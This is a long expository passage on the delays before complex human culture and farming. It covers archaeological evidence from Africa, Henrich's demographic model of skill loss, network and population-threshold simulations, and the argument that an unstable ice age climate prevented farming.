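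The makers of the later Howiesons Poort tools concentrated on blades. They blunted one edge of small pieces to fit them into handles or shafts. The engraved eggshells from Diepkloof date from the same period.

Researchers disagree about how long either tradition lasted. One set of dates, based on when sand grains were last exposed to sunlight, puts each at less than 10,000 years. Other dates from Diepkloof make both much longer. *Neandertal Demise* points out that, by the longer dates, both traditions lasted about as long as comparable toolmaking traditions in Europe at the time. That suggests fairly stable ways of life that eventually ended, rather than the two brief periods of unusual creativity that the short dates suggest.

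*Multi-scalar Analysis of a Southern African Assemblage* (Siemssen, Arthur and colleagues, 2025) reports that after about 57 ka toolmakers worked stone in several ways and often made long points shaped on one face. Very small tools became uncommon, then returned at some sites around 40 ka, but tools as a whole were more varied than in the rather uniform Howiesons Poort. This differs from the usual account, which treats the period after the Howiesons Poort as a decline. The paper also describes hearths and a large grass-filled pit, possibly a place to sleep, from about 43 ka at Ha Makotoko, a rock shelter in Lesotho.

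People had stopped making some distinctive tools, but they had not necessarily become less skilled or inventive. They may have changed their points to suit new prey or a different kind of stone. The disappearance of beads and engravings from a region is harder to explain this way, because ornaments do not become useless when people hunt different prey. But people may have switched to materials that rot, such as wood, feathers or skin.

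### Variability instead of modernity

In American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* (2011), the archaeologist John Shea argues that researchers should stop asking when people became modern. Like Klein's other critics, he points out that the supposed advance kept disappearing. He adds that the category is hard to test because it allows only two answers, modern or not. People today who need a quick cutting edge sometimes make pebble tools that look just like those of *Homo habilis*, a species from about two million years ago. An archaeologist who found only these tools would wrongly conclude that their makers were not modern.

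Shea proposes studying behavioral variability, which he defines as doing everything in "more than one recognizably different way" (quoted in Hoffecker, *Information, complexity and the evolution of Homo sapiens*). Archaeologists can measure this by recording how many ways people made tools at a site. They can then ask whether a difference between sites reflects the available stone, the local climate or how often people moved.

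He tried this with stone tools from eastern Africa. He used a scheme by the archaeologist Grahame Clark to sort toolmaking methods into five types: simple pebble cores, large tools flaked on both faces, prepared cores, long blades, and very small tools cut from blades or flakes. He noted which types appeared at sites from 284,000 to 6,000 years ago. Toolmakers used a wide range of methods throughout this period, and new methods neither accumulated steadily nor appeared in a sudden revolution.

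The result counts against the idea that early *Homo sapiens* could work stone in only a few fixed ways. It also fits the experience of Shea, who makes stone tools himself. Nothing about the 195,000-year-old tools from Omo Kibish struck him as primitive. Their makers worked many kinds of rock effectively.

But the test is not sensitive enough to rule out a large change in behavior. It uses only five types, and a site gets the same score whether its people used small stone blades as knives or as tips for arrows. Later inventions such as nets, boats and beads do not affect the result. Shea calls the scheme "a crude instrument" and regards the study as a first step.

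Shea also doubts that early *Homo sapiens* had limited minds, because no living population does and because competition and predators would soon have eliminated any early people who were less able. Neither point rules out limited minds in the earliest *Homo sapiens*. The shared ability of living people shows only that their common ancestors had it. Natural selection might quickly remove people who lacked an ability that their neighbors had, but only once some people had it.

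Meneganzin and Currie doubt that variability avoids the problems of the trait lists, because measuring it requires deciding what to count, which means drawing up another list. They also think Shea goes too far when he denies that there was any important change. In their view, the remains from 100 to 50 ka show far more cultural complexity and flexibility than those from 300 to 200 ka, and that difference still needs an explanation.

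### Against a single crossing point

Meneganzin and Currie nevertheless agree with Shea that researchers should stop sorting early people into modern and not modern. They call this habit "Rubicon expectation", after the river Julius Caesar crossed to begin a civil war. A researcher who does this chooses a sign of modernity, looks for its earliest appearance, and concludes that the people who left it were modern.

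Archaeologists had already found serious problems with the checklists. In 2003 Christopher Henshilwood and Curtis Marean pointed out that people might start fishing because food was scarce, not because they had become cleverer. Some entries, such as moving with the seasons, had no clear connection with modern minds, since other animals do the same. Bone tools rot away in many parts of Africa, so their absence proves little. Henshilwood and Marean proposed focusing on one especially important sign, the use of symbols.

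Meneganzin and Currie think this repeats the mistake. We cannot tell from a pierced shell what it meant to its owner, or whether it meant anything. The test can also become circular, because researchers who define symbolism as the special mark of *Homo sapiens* and take their examples from *Homo sapiens* sites know in advance that *Homo sapiens* will pass. And if different practices developed at different times and in different places, there may be no line between modern behavior and what came before.

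Meneganzin and Currie also criticize the attention that journals give to the earliest example of anything. They want to know what allowed practices to last and spread, and they look for the answer in how people learned from each other, how groups were organized and how many people there were. The Indonesian hand stencil made news because of its age, but according to Griffith University, people kept painting in the same cave for at least 35,000 years, until about 20,000 years ago. This is more informative for Meneganzin and Currie's question than the record age because it shows a practice that people maintained or returned to.

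The argument is a convincing warning against treating one bead as proof of a modern mind, but it does not show that there was no turning point. Meneganzin and Currie themselves allow for a "threshold" after which innovations might have begun to last, because enough people could pass on skills reliably. That would be a social turning point, and it could have been fairly sudden even if brains did not change.

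### What remains of the puzzle

The African finds undermine one version of the first delay, in which people did almost nothing recognizably modern until about 50,000 years ago, when modern behaviors all appeared together. If these behaviors did not appear together, there is no single event for a mutation to explain.

They fill much less of the early part of the delay. The Kenyan sites have pigment, grindstones and blades at about 300 ka, but the oldest ornaments in the table are from about 142 ka. That leaves more than 140,000 years, or about 5,000 generations, with no secure evidence of beads or other ornaments. Some of the gap must be due to what has survived and where archaeologists have dug. Still, McBrearty and Brooks's claim that modern behavior began with the species depends heavily on whether pigment and new stone tools count as modern behavior. A change in the brain sometime before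 150 ka remains possible.

Even if there was no single delay, culture still accumulated slowly. Scerri and Will say it took "many millennia" for the African population to reach the "critical mass" needed for a ratchet effect, in which each generation keeps what earlier ones learned and adds to it. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* dates the start of additive change to about 100 ka, which by its dating is a hundred thousand years after modern anatomy appeared. *Expanding the causal menu* likewise treats the origin of behavioral modernity as a real transition that needs a cause.

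Klein allowed for some gradual change before 50 ka, writing in 2000 that earlier people "progressively anticipated living people in their behavior" (reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The pace of elaboration of early human culture*, 2006). But he insisted that they were still nonmodern in many important ways, with no unequivocal art or ornaments, and that fully modern behavior appeared only between 50 and 40 ka. Scerri and Will would dispute the date and the cause, but they also think that lasting accumulation came late.

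"Critical mass" does not yet explain that lateness. Testing the idea would require specifying how many people, or how much contact between groups, was enough, and then showing from independent evidence when Africans reached that level. If the only evidence that they had reached it is that culture began to accumulate, the argument is circular.

The mosaic view explains even less about the second delay, because a better reading of the African Middle Stone Age does not show why people who already had beads, engravings and paintings continued to forage until after 12 ka.

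## The view that populations were too small and scattered

People in southern Africa were engraving ochre, making bone tools and threading shells by about 75 ka, but these practices later disappeared instead of building up. One explanation is that people were capable of inventing such things but were too few and too scattered to keep them. On this view, each generation lost about as much skill through poor copying as it gained through invention. The "critical mass" that Scerri and Will think Africans took so long to reach would then be a population large and connected enough to keep its inventions.

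In bowmaking, for example, few apprentices equal their master. If a bowmaker has three apprentices, the best of them will probably be slightly worse than the bowmaker, and the best of the next three slightly worse again. With several hundred apprentices of the same average talent, it is far more likely that one will surpass the master, and everyone in the next generation can then learn from that person.

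### Henrich's equation

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich put this idea into mathematical form to explain why Tasmanians seem to have lost many of their tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia. He suggested that the same reasoning could apply to Paleolithic populations, though critics dispute the Tasmanian case.

In Henrich's model, N adults practice a skill, and z measures how good each of them is at it. N learners then try to copy the best adult. They usually do worse than that adult, and the most common shortfall is α. Their results also vary, because they misunderstand different things, make different mistakes and try different experiments. β measures this spread. Henrich assumes the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side, so a few lucky learners do better than the adult they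 copied.

The change in average skill equals what learners gain by copying the most skilled person instead of an average one, minus what they lose by copying imperfectly.

Comparing the best adult with the average adult gives the gain. In a Gumbel distribution, the average is 0.577β above the most common value. The best of N people is, on average, β(0.577 + ln N) above the most common value, where ln is the natural logarithm. The best adult is therefore β ln N above the average adult.

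To find the loss, compare the learners with the best adult. Their most common result is α below that person's skill. Their average is 0.577β above their most common result, so the average loss is α − 0.577β. Subtracting this loss from the gain gives Henrich's equation, in which Δz̄ is the change in average skill per generation:

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill grows if the right-hand side is positive. This happens when N is greater than a threshold, N*:

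N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

Here exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to pass on. It would be low for a plain throwing club and high for the bone-tipped arrows of Tierra del Fuego, which took 14 steps to make and required seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. A small error at one step could spoil the arrow.

The threshold is about 616 learners if α/β is 7 and about 4,550 if α/β is 9. The table shows how much average skill changes each generation, in units of β.

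| Learners | Easier skill (α/β = 7) | Harder skill (α/β = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.21 | −2.21 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −1.52 |
| 4,000 | +1.87 | −0.13 |
| 5,000 | +2.09 | +0.09 |

A group with 1,000 learners keeps improving at the easier skill while it loses the harder one. (Henrich describes the harder skill as still improving slowly at 4,000 learners, but his equation gives a slight loss there.) This happens because about one learner in 1,100 surpasses the best adult at the easier skill, compared with about one in 8,100 at the harder skill. Among 1,000 learners, at least one will surpass the best adult in about 60 percent of generations for the easier skill, but in only 12 percent for the harder one.

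Because the change in skill depends on the logarithm of the number of learners, each additional learner matters less as the group grows. Doubling the number of learners adds 0.69β to the change in skill, whether the number rises from 100 to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000. A group needs more than seven times as many people to keep a skill with a ratio of 9 as to keep one with a ratio of 7.

Taken literally, the equation makes each skill improve or decline forever. Henrich instead expects a shrinking population to settle at a new level, because people lose the hardest practices first and keep those that are easy enough to pass on. The hardest skill a group can maintain has a ratio of 0.577 + ln N, which is 5.2 for 100 learners, 7.5 for 1,000 and 9.8 for 10,000. A population of constant size could therefore remain at one level of skill for thousands of generations, even if its members learned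 as well as people do today.

The model also explains why a lost skill may stay lost. A gifted person might invent it again, but with too few learners, the next generation will copy it badly and it will fade before many people take it up. Henrich argues that people could reinvent a skill repeatedly without leaving a trace of it in the archaeological record. This makes the view harder to test, because a population that often invents and forgets may leave the same remains as one that never invents anything.

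### What counts as a large population

N is the number of people a learner could realistically copy. Children do not count, and in many societies only men or only women practice a given craft. Henrich estimates a population of 4,000 might contain 800 to 1,000 relevant learners. But N can be much larger than the local group if people often meet members of neighboring groups.

Some of his simplifications matter little. He got the same general pattern with a different bell curve. When he let people learn from their parents part of the time, skill changed more slowly, but the threshold stayed the same. The assumption that everyone can find and copy the best performer is less realistic. It makes progress easier, so real populations might need to be larger than the equation suggests.

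Henrich's most important assumption for the delay is that learning ability is the same in all human populations. But α and β depend on the learners as well as on the skill. Suppose a mutation made people better at copying and lowered the ratio for some craft from 9 to 7. The population threshold would fall from 4,550 to 616, which would help as much as a sevenfold increase in population. Klein could therefore accept the equation and still argue for a late change in the brain. The equation shows that a change in population size could have been enough, but other evidence is needed to establish whether population size did change.

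### A simulation with many small groups

Henrich's model assumes one large group in which everyone can watch the best toolmaker. Stone Age people did not live that way, so *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (Powell, Shennan and Thomas, 2009) extended the model to many small groups linked by migration.

Powell and colleagues scattered the groups across a simulated landscape, and people moved between them at random, usually over short distances. Children learned from their parents and could also learn from more skilled adults. Everyone began with a skill score of 10. The simulation ran for 100 generations, or about 2,800 years, and they averaged the results of 100 runs. They counted skill as accumulating if the average score at the end was above 10.

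Skill rose more when groups were closer together and less when the skill was harder to learn. Once there were about 50 groups, adding more made little difference, but the amount of contact between them still mattered. Migration brought people with different levels of skill into each group, so learners had a better chance of finding someone worth copying. Migration had the same effect as making an isolated group larger, and it helped most with the hardest skills.

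Powell's team then divided the simulated landscape into two regions and made one ten times as densely settled as the other. People could cross the boundary freely, but the denser region remained more skilled throughout. When the densities were equal, the region whose people moved over longer distances remained more skilled. So neighboring populations with the same learning ability could have very different tools for thousands of years, as they seem to have had in Africa.

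The researchers compared the simulation with history using past population densities from a study of mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers. Because mutations build up over time, differences between living people's DNA can be used to estimate how many ancestors they had at different dates. The result is an "effective population size", the size of an idealized population that would show the same genetic diversity. It is usually far below the real number of people, so it is more useful for comparing regions than for estimating their actual populations.

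The population estimate for Europe at 45 ka, when the Upper Paleolithic began there, was 2,905. Powell and colleagues divided this by the habitable area, about 8.9 million square kilometers, to get roughly one person per 3,000 square kilometers. They treated this as the critical density and worked out when other regions had reached it.

| Region | Reached Europe's density | Modern behavior in the record, according to Powell and colleagues |
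|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | about 101 ka | about 90 ka, possibly earlier |
| Middle East and North Africa | about 40 ka | about 45 ka in western Asia |
| Southern Asia | about 52 ka | about 30 ka |
| Northern and central Asia | about 40 ka | about 22 ka for the full range |

The African date is the most interesting result because it falls close to the early beads and engravings and does not require a change in the brain. However, the match is weaker than it looks, because the estimate for Europe could be anywhere between 280 and 15,934, and a critical density at either end of that range would give a very different date for Africa. There is also no independent evidence that Europe had only just reached the critical density at 45 ka.

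The model's dates for Asia are about 20,000 years too early. Powell and colleagues suggest that the genetic method overestimated the Asian populations, or that groups there had too little contact. The Moroccan shell beads, at 82 ka and at least 142 ka, are much older than the model's date for North Africa, but they do not necessarily count against the model. Piercing and threading a shell is probably easier to learn than making a barbed harpoon, so a sparse population might keep doing it.

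The genetic estimates also show no fall in Africa's population between 70 and 40 ka, when many of the early practices disappeared. Powell's team thinks the population may have shrunk as the climate worsened, and that the method could have missed this because it can overlook short collapses.

In a press release reproduced in Cognition and Culture's *Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, Mark Thomas said that successful innovation depends "less on how smart you are than how connected you are". The simulation supports the claim that connections matter, but it did not test whether they matter more than intelligence, because everyone in it was equally good at learning.

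### Contact between groups

Recent hunter-gatherers have far more contact with other groups than the size of their camps suggests. Hill, Wood and colleagues (2014), in *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates*, asked Ache people in Paraguay and Hadza people in Tanzania about adults of the same sex who lived in other bands, covering 1,201 pairs. In a given year, two randomly chosen adults had a 5 to 29 percent chance of cooperating or being able to learn from each other. Even at 5 percent, if each year is independent of the last, two people have a 40 percent chance of such contact within ten years.

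Ritual ties increased contact more than kinship did. A population can create new rituals and alliances without having more children, so learners in two equally populous regions could have very different numbers of people to learn from.

*The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) proposes that this kind of social life explains why culture accumulates in humans but hardly at all in other apes. Hunter-gatherers live in households within camps, and the camps belong to wider networks. Families move camp every 16 days on average, but the interval ranges from 6 days among the Ache to 63 among one Kalahari people. According to Migliano and Vinicius, a male chimpanzee may see about 20 other males use tools during his life, while a hunter-gatherer may observe more than 300 men.

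Too much contact between groups can limit innovation, as can too little. If everyone copies everyone else, the whole population soon does things the same way and has few different ideas to combine. Completely isolated groups develop different practices but cannot share them, and small groups forget much of what they know. A partly connected network avoids both problems because camps can develop their own methods and visitors occasionally bring two methods together. The bow and arrow, for example, combines several separate techniques. In simulations of ideas spreading through the real social networks of living hunter-gatherers, the usual pattern of close ties within camps and movement between them produced such combinations faster.

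A network can also hold more knowledge than any of its members. Migliano and Vinicius report that one BaYaka population in the Congo collectively knew 32 medicinal plants, but no individual knew them all. If such a group breaks up, each part may lose remedies that only people in the other parts knew, even though no one has become less intelligent.

Contact between groups may also explain why innovations appeared briefly and then vanished. In the model in *Greater than the sum of its parts*, a newcomer brings unfamiliar ideas that local people can combine with their own, and the number of tools or practices rises sharply. If newcomers are rare, however, the population cannot keep so many, and the number slowly returns to its earlier level. A cluster of new objects at one site, followed by simpler ones, could therefore reflect an unusual period of contact, even if the population size did not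 change.

This could help explain the Still Bay, whose engravings and beads come from a time when, if Klein and Steele are right, few people lived on the coast. A small population with many visitors might have produced more innovations than we would expect from its size. But we would need evidence of the visitors, such as stone or shells from far away, since otherwise we could use contact to explain any innovation after the fact.

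Migliano and Vinicius suggest that early *Homo sapiens* already had large networks in northern, eastern and southern Africa from about 350 ka, with weaker links between the three regions. They infer these networks, which they call hypothetical, from regional similarities in fossils and tools. They also cite obsidian (a volcanic glass) that people carried more than 160 km. Their clearest example of regular exchange is much later. Chemical analysis of ostrich eggshell beads from 33 ka suggests that people traded them between regions with different environments.

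Early networks would help explain how the species evolved across Africa, but would make the first delay harder to explain. If people were already well connected at 350 ka, a lack of connections cannot explain why ornaments are so rare before 150 ka. The argument works only if the early links were too weak or irregular to support much accumulation, and the proposed map does not show how strong they were.

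### Two stable states

Skill also affects population size. People with better traps, warmer clothing or boats can get more food and live in more places, so the same land can support more of them. A larger population can then maintain still harder skills. Powell and colleagues expected such a feedback but left it out of their simulation. *Phase synchronization between culture and climate forcing* describes a model that includes it. In this model, culture increases the number of people the land can support, and a denser population produces more innovations to offset the loss of knowledge.

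Feedback between population size and skills can create two stable states. A small population with simple skills stays small because it cannot maintain the complex skills that would let it grow, while a large population can maintain them and so stays large. William Gilpin and colleagues used this idea in 2016 to model competition between *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals, and Joe Wakano and colleagues later modeled how the two states would spread across a landscape.

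Kumata, Kadowaki and Wakano (2026), in *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion*, use a simple version in which the land supports a small population until the number of skilled people passes a threshold, and a larger one after that. Only the proportions between these numbers affect the outcome. The proportions in their main example match a region that supports 2,000 people with simple skills and 5,000 with better ones, where the change comes when the population passes 2,600.

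Suppose this region has 2,000 people and no competitors. If a few good years raise the population to 2,400, it is still below the threshold and falls back to 2,000. If it reaches 2,700, there are enough skilled people to increase the food supply, and the population grows toward 5,000. This growth requires no change in anyone's brain, and a small event could start it, such as two bands merging or several good decades in a row.

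The wait before such an event could be very long. If each generation had a one in 5,000 chance of passing the threshold, the average wait would be 5,000 generations, or 140,000 years. The change itself would be fast. A population that can grow by 1 percent a year when food is plentiful would go from 2,600 to 95 percent of the new limit in under 300 years. Even at a tenth of that growth rate, it would take less than 3,000 years. An archaeologist would find a very long period of simple tools followed by what looked like a revolution.

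The large state is also harder to leave than the small one. A population of 2,000 needs to grow by 30 percent to pass the threshold, but one of 5,000 has to lose almost half its people to fall below it. This would help explain why complex culture eventually lasted. If so, the earlier losses in southern Africa happened either because local populations had never reached the large state or because some disaster had severely cut their numbers.

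These figures show that a long delay is possible, but the chance of one in 5,000 is only an illustration. The model does not predict when a real population would pass the threshold. Africa also had many separate populations, each with its own chance. If there were 20, the first should have passed the threshold after about 7,000 years on average, not 140,000. For the model to explain the long delay, the chance must have been much smaller, or success in one region must often have failed to spread.

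### Why success might not spread

Kumata and colleagues modelled how modern humans could spread through a region long before complex culture did. In their model, *Homo sapiens* enters a region occupied by archaic humans such as Neanderthals and spreads in two waves. The first is a small population with simple skills that lives alongside the archaic humans. The second is a large, skilled population that spreads more slowly and eventually replaces them. With values chosen for illustration, the first wave advances by almost 1 km a year and the second by about 0.2 km. Modern humans would therefore cross a region 1,000 km wide nearly 4,000 years before the more complex culture did.

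The second wave may also get stuck where a narrow corridor joins two large areas. When people leave the corridor, they spread out sideways as well as forward, so their density falls. If it falls below the threshold, they cannot keep the skills that supported the larger population. The first wave gets through because it does not depend on a minimum density. In the main example, a corridor about 29 km wide is narrow enough to block the second wave. With a slightly higher skill threshold, a corridor about 80 km wide also blocks it. A somewhat wider corridor only delays the wave.

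Kumata and colleagues suggest that this may have happened at the Sinai Peninsula, between Africa and Asia. A technique for making small blades developed in the eastern Mediterranean and spread into Sinai, but not into northeastern Africa. That fits the model, although a single type of stone tool is weak evidence about population density. People in northeastern Africa may have met the makers of the small blades and preferred their own tools.

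The model gives *Homo sapiens* and archaic humans the same birth rates, mobility and learning ability, so replacement does not require better brains. But *Homo sapiens* starts with a dense and highly skilled population, so the model shows how an advantage could spread but not how *Homo sapiens* gained it. It also covers thousands of years rather than the whole first delay.

Henrich thought that differences in group size and contact might explain why Neanderthals had simpler tools than *Homo sapiens*. *Greater than the sum of its parts* cites genetic estimates that the effective population of Neanderthals was a third as large as that of *Homo sapiens*. In Henrich's equation, this would reduce the change in skill by 1.1β per generation, enough to turn a slow gain into a loss for the hardest skills. Henrich also predicted that if population growth or closer contact caused the rapid change in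 tools, it should have come first, which could distinguish this view from Klein's. But if each increase in skill soon raises the population again, researchers would need very precise dates to see which came first.

The same feedback might apply to the second delay. Kumata and colleagues suggest that farming could have required a minimum number of people or amount of knowledge to last. If so, foragers might have known for thousands of years how to plant seeds without becoming farmers. They did not model this proposal. *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* reports that in most of the agrarian societies it reviews, populations grew after people adopted farming and related techniques. This supports the idea that better techniques increased populations, but it does not show that small populations had kept earlier people from farming.

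## The view that climate held people back

People may have been able to farm, or to keep complex tools, long before the climate allowed it. The case for this view is much stronger for the second delay than for the first.

### Farming in an unstable climate

Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) argue in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* that nobody could have developed farming during the last ice age. They say that after it ended, farming became possible in many places, and competition between groups made it almost unavoidable in the long run.

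Their main evidence comes from ice drilled in Greenland. The ratio of heavy to light oxygen in each layer indicates temperature, and calcium shows how much dust blew in from dry land. In ice up to 80,000 years old, researchers can detect events that lasted little more than a decade. The ice age climate changed sharply over centuries and millennia, often with spikes of warmth or cold lasting ten or twenty years. The climate of the past 11,600 years has been very steady by comparison.

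Greenland is far from where early farmers lived, but sediments from the Arabian Sea, southern Italy and the tropical Atlantic record climate swings that match those in Greenland's ice. Off California, sea temperatures varied by about 8°C between 60 and 18 ka, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene.

Even today, countries lose roughly 10 percent of their crops to bad weather, and some Mexican states may lose up to 40 percent. Richerson and colleagues think that if climate swings were as severe in warmer regions as in Greenland, floods and droughts that now strike once a century might have struck once a decade. Stored grain can feed a village through the winter, but not through several failed harvests in a row.

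Foragers could cope better than farmers because they did not depend on one or two plants. Much later, acorn gatherers in California turned to less favored oaks when the best ones failed. Farmers have to commit to a few species, and in the ice age a plant that did well for twenty years might then have done badly for many more years.

People also needed time to learn how to farm. Many plants contain toxins and little protein, so people who live mainly on plants have to work out how to prepare them and which ones make a balanced diet. They also have to change their yearly round of work. In the Near East, where farming developed unusually fast, the move from ordinary foraging to farming villages took about 4,000 years. An ice age climate would have changed several times in that period, and the local plants would have changed with it.

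Low carbon dioxide also slowed plant growth. The air contained about 190 parts per million during the ice age and about 250 at the start of the Holocene, and plants grow better as the concentration rises over this range. Fossil leaves from the ice age have more of the pores through which plants take in carbon dioxide. The extra pores admitted more of the gas but also let more water escape, at a time when much of the world was already dry. Simulations of the coldest period suggest that the land held 33 to 60 percent less carbon from plants than in the Holocene.

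Dryness also reduced the area where crops could grow and broke it into patches. A group that made some progress toward farming would have had fewer neighbors to exchange ideas with.

Richerson's team cannot say which of these conditions mattered most, but the Younger Dryas, a cold spell that ended about 11.6 ka, helps narrow them down. In the warm period before it, the Natufians of the eastern Mediterranean had settled in villages and gathered wild wheat and barley. When the cold returned, they went back to moving around, and people in the region began to domesticate these plants only after it ended. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout the cold spell, so a shortage of it does not explain why the Natufians stopped living in villages. But the weather became both colder and less stable, so it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

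Other archaeologists, including Ofer Bar-Yosef, think the cold spell pushed the Natufians into their first attempts at cultivation because wild food was running short. Richerson's team replies that the ice age had about 15 similar swings, and none led to farming anywhere. Precise dates might settle the order of events, but radiocarbon dating works poorly for the centuries around 11.6 ka.

*Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the idea that scarcity matters. In its simulation, agents on a grid learned by trial and error how to get food. One plant was nutritious but rare because a useless weed crowded it out. Another provided a little food and grew wild in random places. The agents at first lived on the wild plant. In some runs they later learned to remove the weed, water the nutritious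 plant and stay near it, although nobody had programmed them to farm.

This happened only if wild food was scarce and the agents gave enough weight to future rewards. A number called γ sets that weight by multiplying a reward's value once for each step of waiting. A simulated year lasts about 26 steps. With γ at 0.999, as in the successful example, food a year away keeps 97 percent of its value. At 0.9 it would keep only 6 percent, and the agents would have little reason to plant anything.

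The experiment varied wild food and foresight but not climate stability, so it does not test the main claim about the Pleistocene. It does suggest that an unstable climate could have much the same effect as a low γ, because someone who expects drought to destroy many future harvests has less reason to plant.

### Competition and the spread of farming

Farmers get more food than foragers from the same land, so more of them can live on it. They can then buy land from neighboring foragers, persuade them to farm or drive them away. Even without conflict, farmers who hunt can use up the game that the foragers need. Once some groups farm, it becomes harder for others to keep foraging, an effect Richerson and colleagues call a "competitive ratchet."

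They reject the older idea, associated with Mark Cohen, that the population grew slowly throughout the ice age until people had to farm to feed themselves. Their objection uses a standard equation for population growth:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the number of people in an area, r is the growth rate when food is plentiful, and K is the number the area can support with current skills. Let p be N/K, the population as a share of the limit. The time T that a population needs to grow from a share p₀ to a share p is:

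T = (1/r) × ln[p(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p))]

If the intrinsic growth rate, r, is 1 percent a year, a population can grow from 1 percent to 99 percent of its limit in about 920 years. At the same rate, 10,000 foragers would nearly fill the Old World in about 1,400 years if it could support one person per square kilometer. On these figures, foragers would have faced population pressure tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed.

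The calculation counts against Cohen's idea that populations built up slowly, but it is compatible with the idea that simple skills kept populations small, because such skills would have kept the carrying capacity (K) low.

Farming began independently about ten times. The well-established centers are the Near East, northern and southern China, sub-Saharan Africa, the Andes, Mexico and eastern North America, with New Guinea and Amazonia as less certain cases. People in each well-established center began domesticating local plants when they had no farming neighbors. The table shows some of the dates and includes places where farming arrived from elsewhere.

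| Region | Origin of farming | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Near East | independent | domestication begins after 11.6 ka; farming village at Jarmo by 9 ka |
| Northern China | independent | probably within 1,000 years of the start of the Holocene; oldest dated farming sites 8.5 ka |
| Central Mexico | independent | squash 10 ka; maize 6.2 ka |
| Eastern North America | independent | sunflower and other local plants 6 ka |
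| Atlantic Europe | spread from the Near East | 6 ka |
| Southwestern United States | maize from Mexico | 4 ka |
| Japan | rice from the mainland | 2.5 ka |
| California and Australia | none before European conquest | – |

These dates are the best evidence for the climate view. As far as anyone knows, people had made art and complex tools for tens of thousands of years without farming. Then people on several continents, with no contact between them, began to farm within several thousand years of one another. A worldwide change in climate affected all of them, which a late mutation could not have done.

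The dates also show that a better climate alone was not enough. People in eastern North America domesticated their first plants more than 5,000 years after the Holocene began. By 11 ka, foragers in Japan lived in settled villages, ate many plants and made large amounts of pottery, but the first clear signs of domesticated plants there date to after about 3 ka.

The claim that farming was compulsory "in the long run" is hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that the remaining foragers needed more time. The direction of change is better evidence. Farmers rarely returned to foraging, although some did in the Great Basin of North America and in southern Sweden.

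The ratchet may have worked slowly at first. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, cited evidence from ancient cemeteries that birth rates rose sharply when farming allowed people to settle. But Richerson, Boyd and Efferson (2024), in *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, report newer evidence that early farmers in the Near East grew in number at about the same rate as foragers in western North America. If so, farmers took thousands of years to gain a clear advantage in numbers.

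### The previous warm period

The most serious objection is that the climate had been warm before. *Homo sapiens* lived through an earlier warm period between ice ages, which peaked around 125 ka, and archaeologists have found no sign that anyone farmed then or came close to it.

The climate may have been good enough between about 127 and 117 ka, when some Northern Hemisphere records show a stable period more than twice as long as the change to farming took in the Near East. The air also held more carbon dioxide than it did in the Holocene before industry. People did take advantage of the better climate, but by moving. *The shaping of human diversity* dates an expansion of modern humans within Africa, with some movement into Eurasia, to 130–100 ka. According to the University of Cambridge, earlier migrants left Africa when extra rain in the Saharan and Arabian deserts created "green corridors".

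Richerson and colleagues offer two replies. One is that the earlier warm period may have been less suitable than it seems. Antarctic ice shows a short, sharp peak of warmth in each of the last four warm periods before the Holocene, whereas the Holocene has a long plateau. Greenland ice suggests that the climate around 125 ka was also less stable than today's, but the evidence on stability was mixed when they wrote, because ice movement may have disturbed layers that old and a nearby core did not show the same pattern.

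Their other reply is that people at 125 ka still behaved in archaic ways and probably lacked the mental ability or the culture to develop farming. This is a large concession, because if these people lacked the mental ability, the climate view needs something like Klein's late change in the brain to explain the first delay. If they lacked only the culture, we still need to know why they had accumulated so little of it.

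The objection is weaker against the argument about the last ice age. At Ohalo II, a Pleistocene camp beside the Sea of Galilee, foragers were already eating large-seeded wild grasses and other plants. The basic technology for using such plants was at least 10,000 years old when the Holocene began. By then people had much of the knowledge they needed, so a change in climate could plausibly have been the deciding factor.

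### Climate and the first delay

For the first delay, Richerson and colleagues suggested in a 2009 paper that climate helped determine whether populations were large enough to keep complex tools. Populations grew when and where the climate was good and shrank when it stayed bad, which would help explain the brief periods of innovation in southern Africa.

The paper also suggests that rapid climate change sometimes helped people. As grasslands spread and shrank, herds moved. Human hunters could learn where game had become plentiful and teach others how to hunt it, while lions, wolves and hyenas adjusted more slowly. People might then have competed more successfully with the predators that had kept them rare. Sediment from the Atlantic near Spain suggests that climate swings were stronger in the last ice age than in earlier ones, especially after 60 ka.

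The same climate swings could have both helped hunters and prevented farming, since hunters can follow their food and farmers cannot. But the two suggestions about the first delay can together explain almost any pattern. Researchers could attribute innovations that follow a long spell of good weather to population growth, and those that follow sudden changes to quick learning. To test the view, they would have to say in advance which conditions should produce innovations.

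The difference in climate may also have been too small to explain the delay. In 2001, Richerson's team reported that at least the last five ice ages had climate swings much like those of the most recent one. The Spanish sediment later gave them reason to think the last ice age was more extreme. Yet in 2009 they still described the climates of 250 to 75 ka as "only subtly different" from those of the last cycle, and found the slow progress of that time puzzling. They also warned that parts of their account might be "rank speculation".

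Evidence from Neanderthals provides some support for an outside cause. Richerson, Boyd and Efferson point out that Neanderthal culture also seems to have changed faster near the end of the species' existence, at about the same time as *Homo sapiens* culture did. A shift in climate might explain a change in both species, whereas a mutation in one would not. But Neanderthals may have copied some of their new practices from the *Homo sapiens* who had recently become their neighbors.

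The 2009 paper proposes a more specific reason why complex tools lasted in western Eurasia but came and went in Africa. Skilled hunters may have killed too much game, causing their own numbers to fall and their best tools to be lost. Herds in northern Eurasia, unlike those in Africa, had a refuge in Beringia, the region joining Siberia and Alaska. People could not settle there, perhaps because they found too little wood to burn. To test this proposal, archaeologists would need to check whether African game became scarce shortly before the complex tools disappeared.

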